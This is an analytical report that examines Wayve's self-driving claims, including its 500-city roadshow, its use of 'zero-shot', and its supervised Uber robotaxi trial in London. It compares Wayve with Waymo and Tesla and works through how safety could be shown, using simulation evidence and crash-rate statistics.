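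In November 2026 Tesla released version 15 of its Full Self-Driving software to early-access users in the United States. The network had grown from about one billion parameters to about ten billion, and Tesla's robotaxis run the same software (网通社, *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力*, 2026). Elluswamy told investors in the summer that early versions had driven robotaxis more than 380,000 miles without supervision or a serious accident. This shows that a car with only cameras can drive without a human in some places, but not that it is safer than a person, because an average American driver would have about an even chance of covering that distance without any crash. Tesla also claims a 25-fold fall in critical interventions by drivers but did not give the baseline, as Nedelea points out in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*.

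Waymo's software no longer fits the description of a conventional system. Waymo trains its networks together, so an error in the final path changes parameters back to the part that processes the sensor readings. Waymo researcher Dragomir Anguelov has argued that "end-to-end" describes how you train a system rather than how many parts it has.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system with three networks. One combines camera, radar and lidar readings to react quickly. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third uses both results to predict what other people will do and propose a path. Separate software checks the path before the car follows it.

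In Waymo's car, lidar would measure the distance to the cyclist directly. The first network would represent her with numbers learned in training, which could capture her glance, so the old criticism of hand-written lists largely doesn't apply. If the third network still proposed a path through the space beside the van, the checking software could reject it. Waymo says the sensors it is bringing to London give a view all round the car, day and night.

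Waymo uses world models too. Its latest simulator, announced in February, builds on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and can produce scenes such as snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Ars Technica's *Waymo leverages Genie 3 to create a world model for self-driving cars* (2026). Waymo (2026) says a more efficient version can run longer scenes at large scale. Having a world model like GAIA is therefore not unique to Wayve, and Waymo has far more driverless driving to compare its simulations with.

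Understanding AI concludes that the companies exaggerate their differences. Without the network that combines the sensors, Waymo's design would look much like Wayve's or Tesla's, and Wayve will probably have to add parts that are easier to test as it gets closer to selling its software. I find this persuasive about the networks but less so about the whole car. Waymo keeps maps, rules and a separate check because, it told Reuters, end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Waymo has an interest in saying so, but it has far more experience than Wayve of running cars with nobody at the wheel.

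Wayve is betting that it can enter new markets faster and at lower cost by doing without the HD maps and most of the rules. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, agrees that end-to-end systems should be quicker to develop and deploy. On safety, he told Reuters, "I wouldn't say that one technology is safer than the other."

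## What does driving in 506 cities show?

Driving in 506 cities shows that Wayve's software can drive on unfamiliar roads without an HD map while a person supervises. It doesn't show how well the software drives there, because Wayve hasn't said how often the supervisors had to take over. The figure comes from the AI-500 Roadshow, Wayve's 2025 test across Europe, North America and Japan. Wayve calls the test "zero-shot", which overstates how new many of the cities were to the software.

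### The first 90 cities

Wayve aimed to take one model to 500 cities by the end of 2025. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025), published on 9 June, covers the first 90 cities, which the company visited in 90 days. Its cars drove for more than 10,000 hours with people supervising, about half of that in dense urban areas. They drove through storms on Montana highways, round hairpin bends in the Swiss Alps and down narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

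Wayve's written account does not define a city. The places it names include London, the Swiss town of Schwyz, which has about 15,000 people, and Chiyoda, a ward of central Tokyo. A presentation by Simone Fabris, a Wayve vice president, also lists the neighbouring ward of Minato (Fabris (2025), in *Driving Change*). Tokyo's 23 wards have their own mayors and call themselves cities in English, so Wayve can defend counting them separately, but counting Tokyo as one city would give a lower total.

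Wayve also didn't say how long it spent in each city. The average is 111 hours per city if 10,000 hours are divided among 90 cities, or about 56 hours if only dense urban driving is counted. The actual time could vary widely, for example from hundreds of hours in London to a few hours in Schwyz.

The pace seems to have increased after June. A couple of weeks after the September press rides in Tokyo, Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve had driven in "over 500 cities this year". Wayve had therefore added more than 400 cities in about four months, or over three a day, compared with one a day at the start. If it was using the same number of cars for the same hours, the average time per city must have fallen by about two thirds. It may instead have added cars, or Kendall may have included driving outside the roadshow.

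The exact total of 506 appears in the description of a podcast interview with Kendall, Gradient Dissent's *Uber, Nissan, and Mercedes Chose This Self-Driving Startup* (2026), and in an investor research note, Sacra's *Generalizable Driving Models Enable Expansion*. Wayve itself has been less exact, claiming "over 500 cities" in the February funding release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published and "hundreds of cities" on its home page, *Autonomy for any vehicle, anywhere*. It does not appear to have published a full list of the cities.

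### Did Wayve update the model along the way?

Wayve said it used the same foundation model on every drive in the first 90 cities, with no retraining and no code written for particular regions. For the whole year, "one model" probably includes updated versions. Kendall told Sequoia that Wayve's engineers "iterate" their large models "month on month", and in June the company described the coming legs as opportunities to advance the model.

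Wayve could have updated its model between legs and still truthfully said that it used one model everywhere, as long as it didn't make a special version for each city. But an updated model might have learned from earlier legs. For example, if recordings from Milan in spring went into the model that drove in Turin in autumn, Turin would have been an easier test than Milan. Wayve has not said whether this happened.

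### What "zero-shot" means here

In machine learning, "zero-shot" usually means that a model performs a task without having seen examples of it. Wayve uses the term to mean that engineers did not fine-tune the model for a city before it drove there. The model's general training may still have included recordings of that city.

Wayve's breakdown of the first 90 cities shows how much difference this makes. Fabris's slides give the same percentages as the June report and describe the 14% as "not represented in our training data at all". The numbers of cities below are calculated from the percentages.

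| Recordings of the city in the training data | Share | Cities | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | About 13 | Varese in Italy, Minato in Tokyo |
| A limited amount, from Wayve's partners | 47% | About 42 | Seattle, Vancouver |
| More than that | 39% | About 35 | London |

Wayve's definition of a zero-shot city can include London, where the company has been recording the streets for years. Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* reported that the system drove zero-shot in all the cities on the roadshow. That can be true by Wayve's definition, but only about 13 of the first 90 cities meet a stricter one, which requires that the model had never learned from the city.

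Wayve also says that 62% of the 90 cities were new to its own test fleet. The first two rows of the table add up to 61%, so those rows probably describe nearly the same group of cities. In most of the cities new to Wayve's fleet, a partner's vehicles had already collected some data. In June 2026 City AM reported that Wayve had tested in more than 500 cities "without first collecting local data". For the first 90, this is right for most cities if it means data Wayve collected itself, but wrong if it includes data from partners.

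Even the 13 unseen cities were partly familiar. Minato is in central Tokyo, one of four areas where Wayve said its own fleet collected training data. The most likely explanation for Minato being unseen is that engineers trained the roadshow model before they had recordings from Tokyo, where Kendall put Wayve's first drive at around May 2025. Varese is about an hour's drive from Milan, and recordings from elsewhere in Italy could have taught the model about Italian signs and driving habits.

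The Seattle results are still evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar streets, though weaker evidence that it could handle a country absent from its training data. A few hours of partners' video from Seattle can't cover every junction there, and an ordinary London drive includes scenes that no car has recorded before.

Wayve has not published a similar breakdown for the 400 or so later cities, so the share of those with no data could be higher or lower than 14%.

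### The 500 hours of American data

An earlier test measured more directly how Wayve's model drives in a new country. Wayve began driving in the United States in October 2024 with a model that had learned mainly in Britain. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, Wayve first tested the model there without further training. It then trained the model on 500 hours of American driving, collected over eight weeks, and tested it again.

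Wayve said in a post on Glassdoor's *Wayve Company Updates* that the model was then "approaching our UK performance benchmark". Stronger descriptions appear in EV Magazine, where the caption on Wayve's chart claims "parity" with Britain, and in UKTN (2025), which reported an "equivalently successful performance". Kendall later told Sequoia that hundreds of hours of data had brought the model within 10% of Wayve's best performance, which supports "approaching" rather than "parity".

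At an average of 25 miles an hour, five hundred hours of driving is only 12,500 miles, roughly what one American driver covers in a year. If that is enough to teach the model to keep right and to turn right at a red light, Wayve can prepare for a new country cheaply. This may matter more than the number of cities for a company that wants to sell to carmakers around the world.

The result is hard to interpret as a measure of safety, though, because Wayve compared its American driving only with its own British driving. The meaning of "within 10%" also depends on the measure, which Kendall did not name. Two invented cases show the difference:

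- The measure is the distance between takeovers, and the British figure is 100 miles. A result 10% worse is 90 miles, which passengers would hardly notice.
- The measure is the share of junctions the car handles correctly, and the British figure is 99.9%. A result 10% worse is about 90%. The car would make a mistake at one junction in ten instead of one in 1,000.

Wayve published the result of its American test in March 2025, before its cars had driven in most of the roadshow's first 90 cities. By the time they reached Seattle, the model had probably already learned American road rules, so the drive there tested how it handled a new city rather than a new country's rules.

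Wayve says later countries needed less data. Its Glassdoor post reports a threefold improvement in zero-shot testing in Germany within about a month, but gives no starting figure. In Japan, according to EVMagz, the cars drove successfully from the first day, and Wayve then adapted the model with small, targeted sets of data. Kendall attributes this to the rules each country shares with earlier ones. In Germany, for example, the model still had to drive on the right, as in America, but had to stop turning right at red lights, which America generally allows and Germany doesn't.

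Wayve divides driving into safety, "flow" (how smooth and comfortable the ride is) and "utility" (navigation and understanding signs). Kendall said that the figures for safety and flow were almost uniform across countries, but that utility was harder because of new languages, signs and driving cultures. If the safety figures really are uniform, an improvement in one country should carry over to others, which would be very valuable to Wayve. But the figures could be uniformly mediocre, and Wayve has not published them. Utility can also affect safety, for instance when a car misreads a sign that closes a lane to traffic.

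### A 20-minute ride in Detroit

Tech Brew's *UK-based self-driving startup Wayve takes its tech on the road* (2025) gives an outsider's view of one stop on the roadshow. The reporter, Jordyn Grzelewski, rode through central Detroit in a Mustang Mach-E with six cameras and one radar. At a right turn, the car waited for a cyclist who was about to cross. Later it stopped at a junction where a construction worker was directing traffic by hand. The safety driver gestured back to the worker, took the controls and drove through.

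The car did nothing dangerous at the roadworks. A driver-assistance product can acceptably stop and let the human take over, but a driverless taxi would have had to understand the gestures or call a remote assistant to avoid blocking the junction.

The ride took 20 minutes and followed a route that Wayve had planned in advance. Grzelewski did not report that anyone had rehearsed the route, but a company can choose one that avoids junctions its software handles badly. One takeover in 20 minutes is also weak evidence of the usual rate. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one takeover every four minutes to one every 13 hours.

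### Why the number of cities is not a measure of reliability

Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 supervised hours in the same 90 cities. Safety drivers take over every ten hours in one company's cars, or 1,000 times in all, and every ten minutes in the other's, or 60,000 times. Both companies could announce that their software had driven in 90 cities without HD maps, although the first system would be 60 times as reliable, measured by time between takeovers.

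The roadshow supports Wayve's claim about maps. A company that had to survey every street first would have struggled to start driving in a new city each day. Sacra goes further and calls Wayve "the clearest proof point" that expansion no longer takes months of mapping, local validation and custom engineering. The roadshow is good evidence for the mapping part, but it can't show that local validation is unnecessary, because a human was there to step in if the system made a mistake.

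To turn the roadshow into a measure of reliability, Wayve would need to publish:

- its definition of a city, and the hours and miles it drove in each one
- which version of the model drove there, and what local data that version had learned from
- how staff chose the routes, and whether the results include the first attempt on each
- every takeover, with the reason for it and the weather, light, traffic and type of road at the time
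- what would probably have happened if the safety driver had not acted.

The last item matters because takeovers have many causes. A nervous safety driver intervenes more often than a relaxed one, and some takeovers only correct a wrong turn. Engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit something, but the accuracy of that estimate depends on the simulator.

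With these data, Wayve could test its main claim by comparing how often safety drivers prevented likely collisions in cities that were new to the model and in familiar ones. Suppose it drove 50 hours in each city, and safety drivers prevented 65 likely collisions in 650 hours across the 13 new cities and 35 in 1,750 hours across the 35 most familiar ones. That would be one every 10 hours in the new cities and one every 50 hours in the familiar ones, a fivefold difference too large to blame on chance. If the two rates were about equal, Wayve would have excellent evidence that its software generalises.

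Even if the rates were equal, the car would not be ready to drive alone, because one prevented collision every 50 hours is far too many for a driverless taxi. Serious crashes are also so rare that a 10,000-hour test would be too short to measure their rate.

### Similar tests by rivals

In the February release that Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan published, Wayve called itself the "first and only" self-driving company to have tested zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities on three continents within a year. The claim is so specific that it may well be true, but Tesla's customers already use its supervised software in towns and cities across North America, also without HD maps. That gives Tesla broader evidence from everyday use, although Wayve's tests, which its own staff supervised, covered more kinds of road system.

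Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving lorries, also makes a zero-shot claim, but about a new vehicle rather than a new place. It says its software drove a new Volvo lorry on highways and city streets without any new data or fine-tuning, and was "fully performant from the very first mile". Wayve also needs its software to move between vehicles, and could usefully adopt Waabi's stricter definition, which rules out new simulation data as well. But "fully performant", like Wayve's own description, is not a rate that anyone can check.

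Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance in the American cities where it operates. This is the company's own comparison, but it has a rate, a baseline and a defined area. Wayve's roadshow has no comparable figure. Waymo's figure is also based on much more driving. If Wayve's cars averaged 25 miles an hour, the first 10,000 hours of the roadshow covered about 250,000 miles. Waymo says its cars drive over 4 million miles a week without a human driver, so they cover that distance in less than half a day.

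## What are Wayve's cars on Uber doing today?

Since 3 September 2026, Wayve's software has been driving Uber passengers around London with a safety driver at the wheel of every car. The service has permission for only 15 cars, and neither company has set a date for removing the safety drivers. Wayve and Uber plan to start a second service in Tokyo by the end of 2026, but as of early December there was no public confirmation that it had begun.

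### The London service

According to *TfL licenses robotaxis for supervised Uber trips in London* (Ingham, 2026), the cars are electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with camera pods on the roof and mirrors, as well as small radar units. Passengers can't order one directly, but Uber may assign one to anyone who requests an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Electric, at the normal fare. Passengers can raise their chances of getting one by changing a setting in the app, or switch to an ordinary Uber before the car arrives.

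The service covers all of London except the airports. This is a large area for a new robotaxi service, but a safety driver makes it much easier to cover because the software doesn't have to handle every street alone. Kendall told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times the roadworks (*Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, 2026).

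Transport for London (TfL), the city's taxi and minicab regulator, licensed the cars in August as private hire vehicles, the legal category for minicabs. It approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). If the year began when the cars were licensed, the approval expires around August 2027.

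A private hire car must have a licensed driver who stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible throughout the journey. Wayve and Uber need a separate permit to remove that driver. No operator in London had finished the first stage of the permit process by 4 September, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Popa calls the reason for the driver "legal rather than technical". The law does require a driver, but Wayve and Uber have not publicly shown that the cars could manage without one.

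Far more people want to try the service than 15 cars can carry. Wayve and Uber say that over 140,000 Londoners have signed up. Even if each car made 20 trips a day, which would be a busy schedule, the fleet would need more than 15 months to give each of them one ride. But those who signed up are under 2% of London's population and are unusually keen. In June, YouGov surveyed 1,053 adults for the London Assembly (2026) and found that 42% opposed introducing driverless cabs.

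### A trip from request to drop-off

If someone in Camden requests an UberX to Brixton, Uber's app shows her the fare, finds a car, tells her if it is one of Wayve's and lets her accept or switch. Uber owns and operates the vehicles, according to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, so it is responsible for having a charged, working car nearby.

When the car arrives, the rider unlocks the doors with the app. She may get a short safety briefing, which took 30 seconds on one journalist's ride. She then starts the trip from the app or a screen in the car. The screen works in 64 languages and shows the path the car plans to take. Riders hardly need it while they can talk to a driver, but they will if the front seats are ever empty.

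Wayve's software now steers, accelerates, brakes and chooses lanes on the way to Brixton. The safety driver watches the road and can take over at any moment. Popa reports that Olivia Solon of Bloomberg took a ride on a wet morning in launch week and saw the driver's hands hovering over the wheel.

In the London service, a licensed safety driver can also decide whether to bend the rules when good driving calls for it. In Arise News' *Uber, Wayve Launch London’s First Robotaxi Service*, Warwick professor Siddartha Khastgir gives the example of mounting the kerb to let an ambulance past.

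The passenger gets out at Brixton, and Uber collects the fare. The app doesn't show a tip prompt, although a professional driver has been at the wheel for the whole journey.

### What happened on early rides

A human operator took control during at least two early rides. One was a demonstration ride that Agence France-Presse took near Big Ben on 1 September, two days before the launch. The operator briefly took control at a junction, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service*, which did not give the reason.

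The other takeover is better documented. Arise News describes a British journalist's largely smooth trip through central London as a customer. The car got through traffic near a demonstration outside Parliament, then roadworks and traffic lights. At a mini-roundabout, it gave way to a cyclist, who waved it on. On a narrow side road, the back doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded inside, and the safety driver took over.

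Wayve later said the driver had chosen to intervene and that it was confident its software would have handled the situation. Wayve may be right, since the car had already braked. But an alarm would make most people reach for the wheel, and once the driver intervened, nobody could see what the software would have done next. Wayve could estimate this by replaying the scene in simulation, but it does not appear to have published one.

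In June, members of the London Assembly rode in a Wayve car around Islington for 15 minutes and found it "really quite dull", according to *London politicians trial driverless taxis in Islington* (2026) in the taxi trade magazine PHTM. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026) includes a cab driver's account of two autonomous cars stuck face to face. This isn't good evidence about Wayve, because it is unclear whose cars they were and Waymo was also driving in London by then.

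A handful of rides is too few to estimate the takeover rate precisely, but it can be enough to rule out a very low one. Suppose journalists and other guests took ten rides around the launch, and two included a takeover. If safety drivers took over on only one trip in 100, the chance of two or more takeovers in ten rides would be about 0.4%. Even if there were several more uneventful rides that nobody wrote about, the rate was probably higher than one in 100. A takeover doesn't mean the car would otherwise have crashed, because safety drivers who are legally responsible for the car and have a journalist in the back have good reason to step in early.

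Uber and Wayve could settle the matter with their own records, but by early December no totals for trips, takeovers, crashes or complaints were public. The number of takeovers would be the most useful. If the 15 cars each drove 80 miles a day, they would have covered about 110,000 miles in the first three months. An average American driver has roughly an 80% chance of driving that far without a police-reported crash, so even a crash-free record would be only weak evidence that the cars are safer than people.

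Sarfraz Maredia, who runs Uber's autonomous business, said the launch would "build credibility with consumers as well as with the government" (Sandle, 2026, *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis*). It could easily build credibility with consumers, because passengers can tell whether a ride was comfortable. But officials should want to see how often the safety drivers had to prevent a serious incident.

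### What Wayve and Uber promised

On 10 June 2025, Wayve and Uber announced plans for "public road trials of fully autonomous vehicles" in Britain, starting in London, as Cambridge's Department of Engineering reported. The government was preparing a scheme to allow commercial services with no human on board, and expected the public to be able to book rides from spring 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that the cars would have a person in the driver's seat at first and become fully driverless later.

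By February 2026, when Wayve announced its funding round, the wording had changed to "commercial trials". The London service fits this description better than the earlier wording, because a trial with a driver in every car can still be commercial if passengers pay. However, Fortune (2026) described the planned trials as part of Britain's move towards national rules for self-driving vehicles, while the service that opened in September runs under ordinary minicab licences.

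In June 2026, Wayve said that a licensed operator would be behind the wheel at launch and that driverless operations would begin "in the future". Kaity Fischer said the company was ready and waiting for "a couple last approvals", according to *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*, a news story reposted by the University of Georgia.

| | Plan in June 2025 | Position in early December 2026 |
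|---|---|---|
| First public rides | Spring 2026 | 3 September 2026 |
| Person at the wheel | At first, then nobody | In every car, with no end date |
| Legal basis | New scheme allowing trials without a human | Private hire licences, which require a driver |
| Vehicle | Developed with an unnamed global carmaker | Modified Ford Mustang Mach-E |

The supervised part of the plan therefore started about three months late, and the driverless part has not started. Part of the delay was outside the companies' control, because the government did not open its permit scheme until 15 May. Sandle also mentions delays at TfL, but TfL's director of transport strategy told Arise News that TfL was "not holding up any decision" and was taking time to get it right. Earlier in 2026, officials and companies had talked of Londoners hailing driverless cars by the end of the year. Arise News now considers that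 unlikely.

In 2025, Kendall spoke of putting the software into service with "a global OEM partner", meaning a carmaker, and Wayve said it would give details within months. The London service instead uses the Mach-E, a model Wayve was already using for tests. Modified test cars are a sensible way to start a supervised service, since the safety driver can take over if a part fails. For a driverless service, Wayve will need cars with backup brakes, steering and power, and the companies have not said that the London Mach-Es have these.

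Khastgir welcomed the launch but argued in the University of Warwick's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026) that companies should introduce the technology gradually and that nobody "should simply arrive in London" and deploy it. On that view, a small supervised trial is a reasonable first step. How much it helps with the next step depends on what Wayve learns from the takeovers and whether it shares the results outside the company.

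### Tokyo

The Tokyo pilot is due to use the Nissan Leaf robotaxi described earlier, which has lidar and backup systems. It should therefore be better preparation for driverless service than London, although it is also due to start with safety drivers.

Uber has chosen Hinomaru Kotsu, a Tokyo taxi operator, to run the depots and charging for the cars (Holloway, 2026, *Uber taps Hinomaru Kotsu to run Tokyo robotaxi pilot fleet*). An established taxi company already knows how to clean, park and dispatch a fleet, so Uber doesn't have to build that operation from scratch.

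The pilot had almost certainly not begun in September, when The Next Web described it as something Uber "is running" with Wayve and Nissan. On 4 September, Lewis (2026) wrote in *Uber just launched the UK's first autonomous rides in London* that the Leafs were due on Uber later in the year, and News On Japan's *Tokyo Plans Self-Driving Ride Trial This Year* (2026) gave the same timetable that day. No launch had become public by the first days of December, which left Wayve, Uber and Nissan less than a month to meet their target.

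### The ten other places

Kendall called London the beginning of a "global rollout with Uber" in Tech.eu's *Londoners can now hail Wayve autonomous vehicles through Uber* (2026). The plan covers 12 markets, but the companies appear to have named only London and Tokyo. There are no known launch dates, permits or fleets for the other ten, which may not all be cities, since a "market" could be a whole country.

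Wayve's other activities are weak evidence of which places are on the list. Wayve has driven in hundreds of cities, has a base near Stuttgart and is working with the French government, but none of this commits Uber to offering rides in Germany or France. The plan can't have already started in Zagreb, where Uber opened a robotaxi service in August, because the London service was the first public one to use Wayve's software.

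None of the cars in these services comes from Stellantis. The London cars are Fords and the Tokyo cars will be Nissans. Stellantis could supply vehicles for some of the ten remaining markets, but the June memorandum does not assign it any markets.

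## Can Wayve's system be shown safe without a driver?

Wayve may be able to show that its system is safe without a driver, but its public evidence doesn't do so yet, and the London trial is too small to settle the question. Even if the trial's 15 cars drove for a year without injuring anyone, the software could still be several times as dangerous as an average British driver. Wayve will also need evidence from simulation and from its safety drivers' takeovers, and outsiders will have to decide how far to trust a neural network whose workings they can't interpret.

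### The black-box dispute

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see what goes in and what comes out, but not why. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, calls Wayve's software the "most advanced" but finds it "difficult to peer into it and see how it makes decisions", according to the Reuters article in Claims Journal. Nissan plans to sell cars with this software and has good reason to praise it, which makes his doubt somewhat more credible.

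In practice, an end-to-end model is harder to fix than hand-written rules. If a rule makes a car brake too late, an engineer can find it and change it. To correct the same fault in an end-to-end model, engineers retrain it, which changes a huge number of parameters at once. The new version may handle that situation better but another one worse.

Waymo keeps rules, maps and a separate check alongside its networks because it thinks end-to-end models alone can't guarantee safety at scale. A separate check can make a car safer and also make its safety easier to prove. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 10,000 miles, and a separate program fails to catch one dangerous path in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous path gets through once every million miles. Engineers could measure the network's error rate in tens of thousands of miles, and the checking program's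 in a few hundred staged tests. They would need millions of miles to confirm the same level of safety for a network with no check.

The weak point is the assumption that the mistakes are unrelated, and Wayve's best argument challenges it. As Vijay Badrinarayanan argued, rules become brittle in situations the people who wrote them didn't foresee, and a network often makes mistakes in those situations too. For example, a rule against crossing a solid white line could keep a car next to a burning lorry, and a rule about pedestrians doesn't help if the software mistakes someone lying in the road for a bin bag. A network that had learned to be careful in unfamiliar scenes, as people are, wouldn't need a rule for every case.

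This is a good argument against relying on rules alone, but Waymo doesn't do that. It also depends on the network detecting that a scene is unfamiliar, and neural networks can make wrong predictions with high confidence. Wayve could test the claim by running its model on increasingly strange scenes and measuring whether the car slows down.

Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who wouldn't call either approach safer, runs a research group that works with Wayve on safety testing, which makes that refusal more telling. Phil Koopman of Carnegie Mellon considers Wayve's way of handling unusual situations one of several that may succeed. The forecast of at least another decade, mentioned earlier, is for the whole industry rather than Wayve in particular.

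Many developers now combine the two approaches. A sponsored account of a September conference in Japan, 日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで* (2026), describes an Nvidia design in which a conventional system and a learned one each propose a path, and a separate layer chooses between them. A PwC consultant there said that combining rules for safety limits with end-to-end AI for judgement had become the mainstream method.

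A neural network needs far more testing than a learner driver. Britain licenses people after a driving test of about 40 minutes, although they are black boxes too. A short test is enough because examiners already know a great deal about people. For example, someone who stops for a child will also stop for a child in a Halloween costume, which nobody can assume of a neural network.

### Safety cases and Wayve's framework

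A safety case is a structured argument that a particular system is acceptably safe in a particular environment. It includes claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. For a driverless taxi, the main claim might be that the car is safe enough to carry passengers in inner London at up to 30 miles an hour. Narrower claims would support it, for example that the car detects cyclists in the dark and stops safely if its computer fails. An assessor looks for gaps, such as relying on a thousand hours of summer driving to show that the car is safe on wet November evenings.

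Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve can't "just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". He said it needs a design that is "functionally safe" and also supports a "behavioral safety case". Functional safety covers faulty parts, such as the failed brake controller described earlier, and engineers have decades of experience with it. The behavioural case has to cover bad decisions by a car that is working normally. This is the harder part for an end-to-end model, because no single line of code makes the car leave room for a cyclist, so engineers have to show that it does so in a very large number of tests.

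Wayve calls its approach the "Safety 2.0 framework". According to kvynlim's unofficial compilation, the driving model is one of several layers. Engineers can detect faults by comparing the model's extra outputs, such as estimated distances, with expected values. Rule-based functions provide the kind of emergency response that Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, examines. Other safety systems, which people can interpret, work independently of the driving model. If this is accurate, Wayve's approach is closer to Waymo's than the public argument suggests. Wayve doesn't appear to have published how often these layers catch a bad decision or brake unnecessarily.

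Level 4 also requires a fallback manoeuvre, the safe stop described earlier. The London trial will provide little evidence about this, since the safety driver is the fallback. But it is one of the easier things to demonstrate, because engineers can disconnect a camera or cut power to a computer hundreds of times on a test track and count how often the car stops somewhere safe. Wayve does not appear to have published any such results.

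Wayve has been more open about how to check its data. With Khastgir's group it developed a framework called OASISS, which the University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes in three steps:

1. Check that the training and test data cover the conditions the car could meet, including some outside its operating domain. A car that isn't designed for snow still needs snowy examples if it will work in London, where it occasionally snows.
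2. Check that the data contain those conditions in realistic proportions, such as the right amount of rain.
3. Where the data fall short, have the developer explain why the system is still safe.

OASISS can show that snow is missing from the data, but a car can train on thousands of snowy scenes and still drive badly in snow. The university therefore goes too far when it says the framework will determine whether a self-driving product is safe enough for the road. The third step also lets developers justify leaving a gap in the data, so it works only if whoever reads their argument is sceptical.

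Uber requires every self-driving car on its network to meet its safety guidelines (Uber, 2025), which include an appendix on testing as cars move towards driverless operation. But Uber owns part of Wayve and wants the service to succeed, so its approval can't replace an independent assessment.

### Do simulated failures predict real ones?

Wayve tests its models in simulation, using Ghost Gym to rebuild scenes its cars have recorded and the GAIA world models to generate new ones.

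According to kvynlim, engineers can use Ghost Gym to replay a moment when a safety driver took over and see how a new version of the model handles it. If the old model drifted towards a parked van, they can check that the new one doesn't, and keep the scene as a permanent test for later versions. This partly answers the repair problem, because the test would reveal the mistake if retraining brought it back. Ghost Gym also models how the surroundings change when the car acts differently, but simulating moving pedestrians and cyclists, the people a London robotaxi most needs to avoid, is still an open research problem.

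GAIA-3 can turn an ordinary recording into a near-crash, for example by making another car drift across the lane, and can generate versions of Euro NCAP's tests. Wayve's engineers check the results against lidar measurements. This check can reveal a van in the wrong place, but not a cyclist who behaves unrealistically. When GAIA-3 changes only the path of Wayve's car, the scene stays realistic for a second or two, but after that a real cyclist would start to react to the car's new path.

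*Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that simulated tests closely mirrored real driving in early studies, and that the share of synthetic tests that had to be rejected fell fivefold. Wayve gave no correlation, number of tests or starting rejection rate. A fall from 50% to 10% would leave one generated test in ten unusable, while a fall from 5% to 1% would leave one in a hundred. It is also unclear whether the simulator predicted the car's failures. If a car handles 99% of junctions well, a simulator that shows it succeeding every time is right 99% of the time but misses every failure.

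Research on other companies' software gives some reason for optimism. *Sim2Val* (2025) compared recordings of an end-to-end model driving on real roads with simulations that replayed two seconds of each event and generated the next eight. Simulated and real results correlated highly for how well the car kept to the centre of its lane and how close it came to other road users. Both measure ordinary driving, though, and crashes are much rarer.

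*Sim2Val* also shows how simulation can reduce the amount of expensive testing. If ρ is the correlation between a cheap test and an expensive one, and cheap tests are plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value. For junctions in a public driving benchmark, ρ² was 0.568, so engineers would need only about 43% as many expensive tests for the same precision. Even if the same relationship held for injury crashes, which is a big assumption, simulation would cut the necessary road miles by a little more than half.

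The best predictor of driving performance can also change with the setting. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested how well errors on recorded data predict real driving. A measure that gave more weight to moments of uncertainty was the best predictor overall in simulation and best predicted whether a real car completed its route. A simpler error measure better predicted the quality of real driving. The simulator lacked the potholes and brick roads that made a big difference on real streets.

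Direct comparisons are difficult because nobody can get the same people to repeat the same moves at a real junction. *DriveE2E* (2025) gives this as a reason for not running controlled road tests, and adds that staging the traffic could endanger other road users. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that driving models can perform much worse in a city, in weather or with a sensor layout unlike those they trained on. It asks developers to report failures from tests in which the model's actions affect what happens next.

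Wayve and Warwick are working on this problem in a project called DriveSafeSim. According to Zenzic, a British body, one aim is to show that simulation is a credible way to train and test self-driving cars. This implies that Wayve can't yet assume its simulator is credible.

### How many miles would be enough?

The simplest evidence would be a long record of driving without serious crashes. Suppose a fleet drives N miles without one, and r is its true crash rate per mile. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of such a clean record is:

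P(no crashes) = e^(−rN)

The 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives rN = 2.996, so the limit is almost exactly:

r = 3 ÷ N

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If each of the 15 London cars drove 150 miles every day for a year, the fleet would cover 15 × 150 × 365 = 821,250 miles. If it had no crashes of a given kind in that distance, the upper limit on the rate of such crashes would be 3 ÷ 821,250, or about one every 274,000 miles. At the more cautious 80 miles a day used earlier for this fleet, the limit would be one every 146,000 miles.

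Britain has roughly 100,000 injury collisions and 1,600 road deaths a year, over about 330 billion vehicle miles. Crashes without injuries are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate for all police-reported crashes at about 2.1 per million miles.

| Event | Average for human drivers | Upper limit after one clean year in London | Clean miles needed to rule out a worse-than-average rate | Time for 15 cars |
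|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash (United States) | One per 480,000 miles | 1.7 times the average | 1.4 million | Under 2 years |
| Injury collision (Britain) | One per 3.3 million miles | 12 times the average | 10 million | 12 years |
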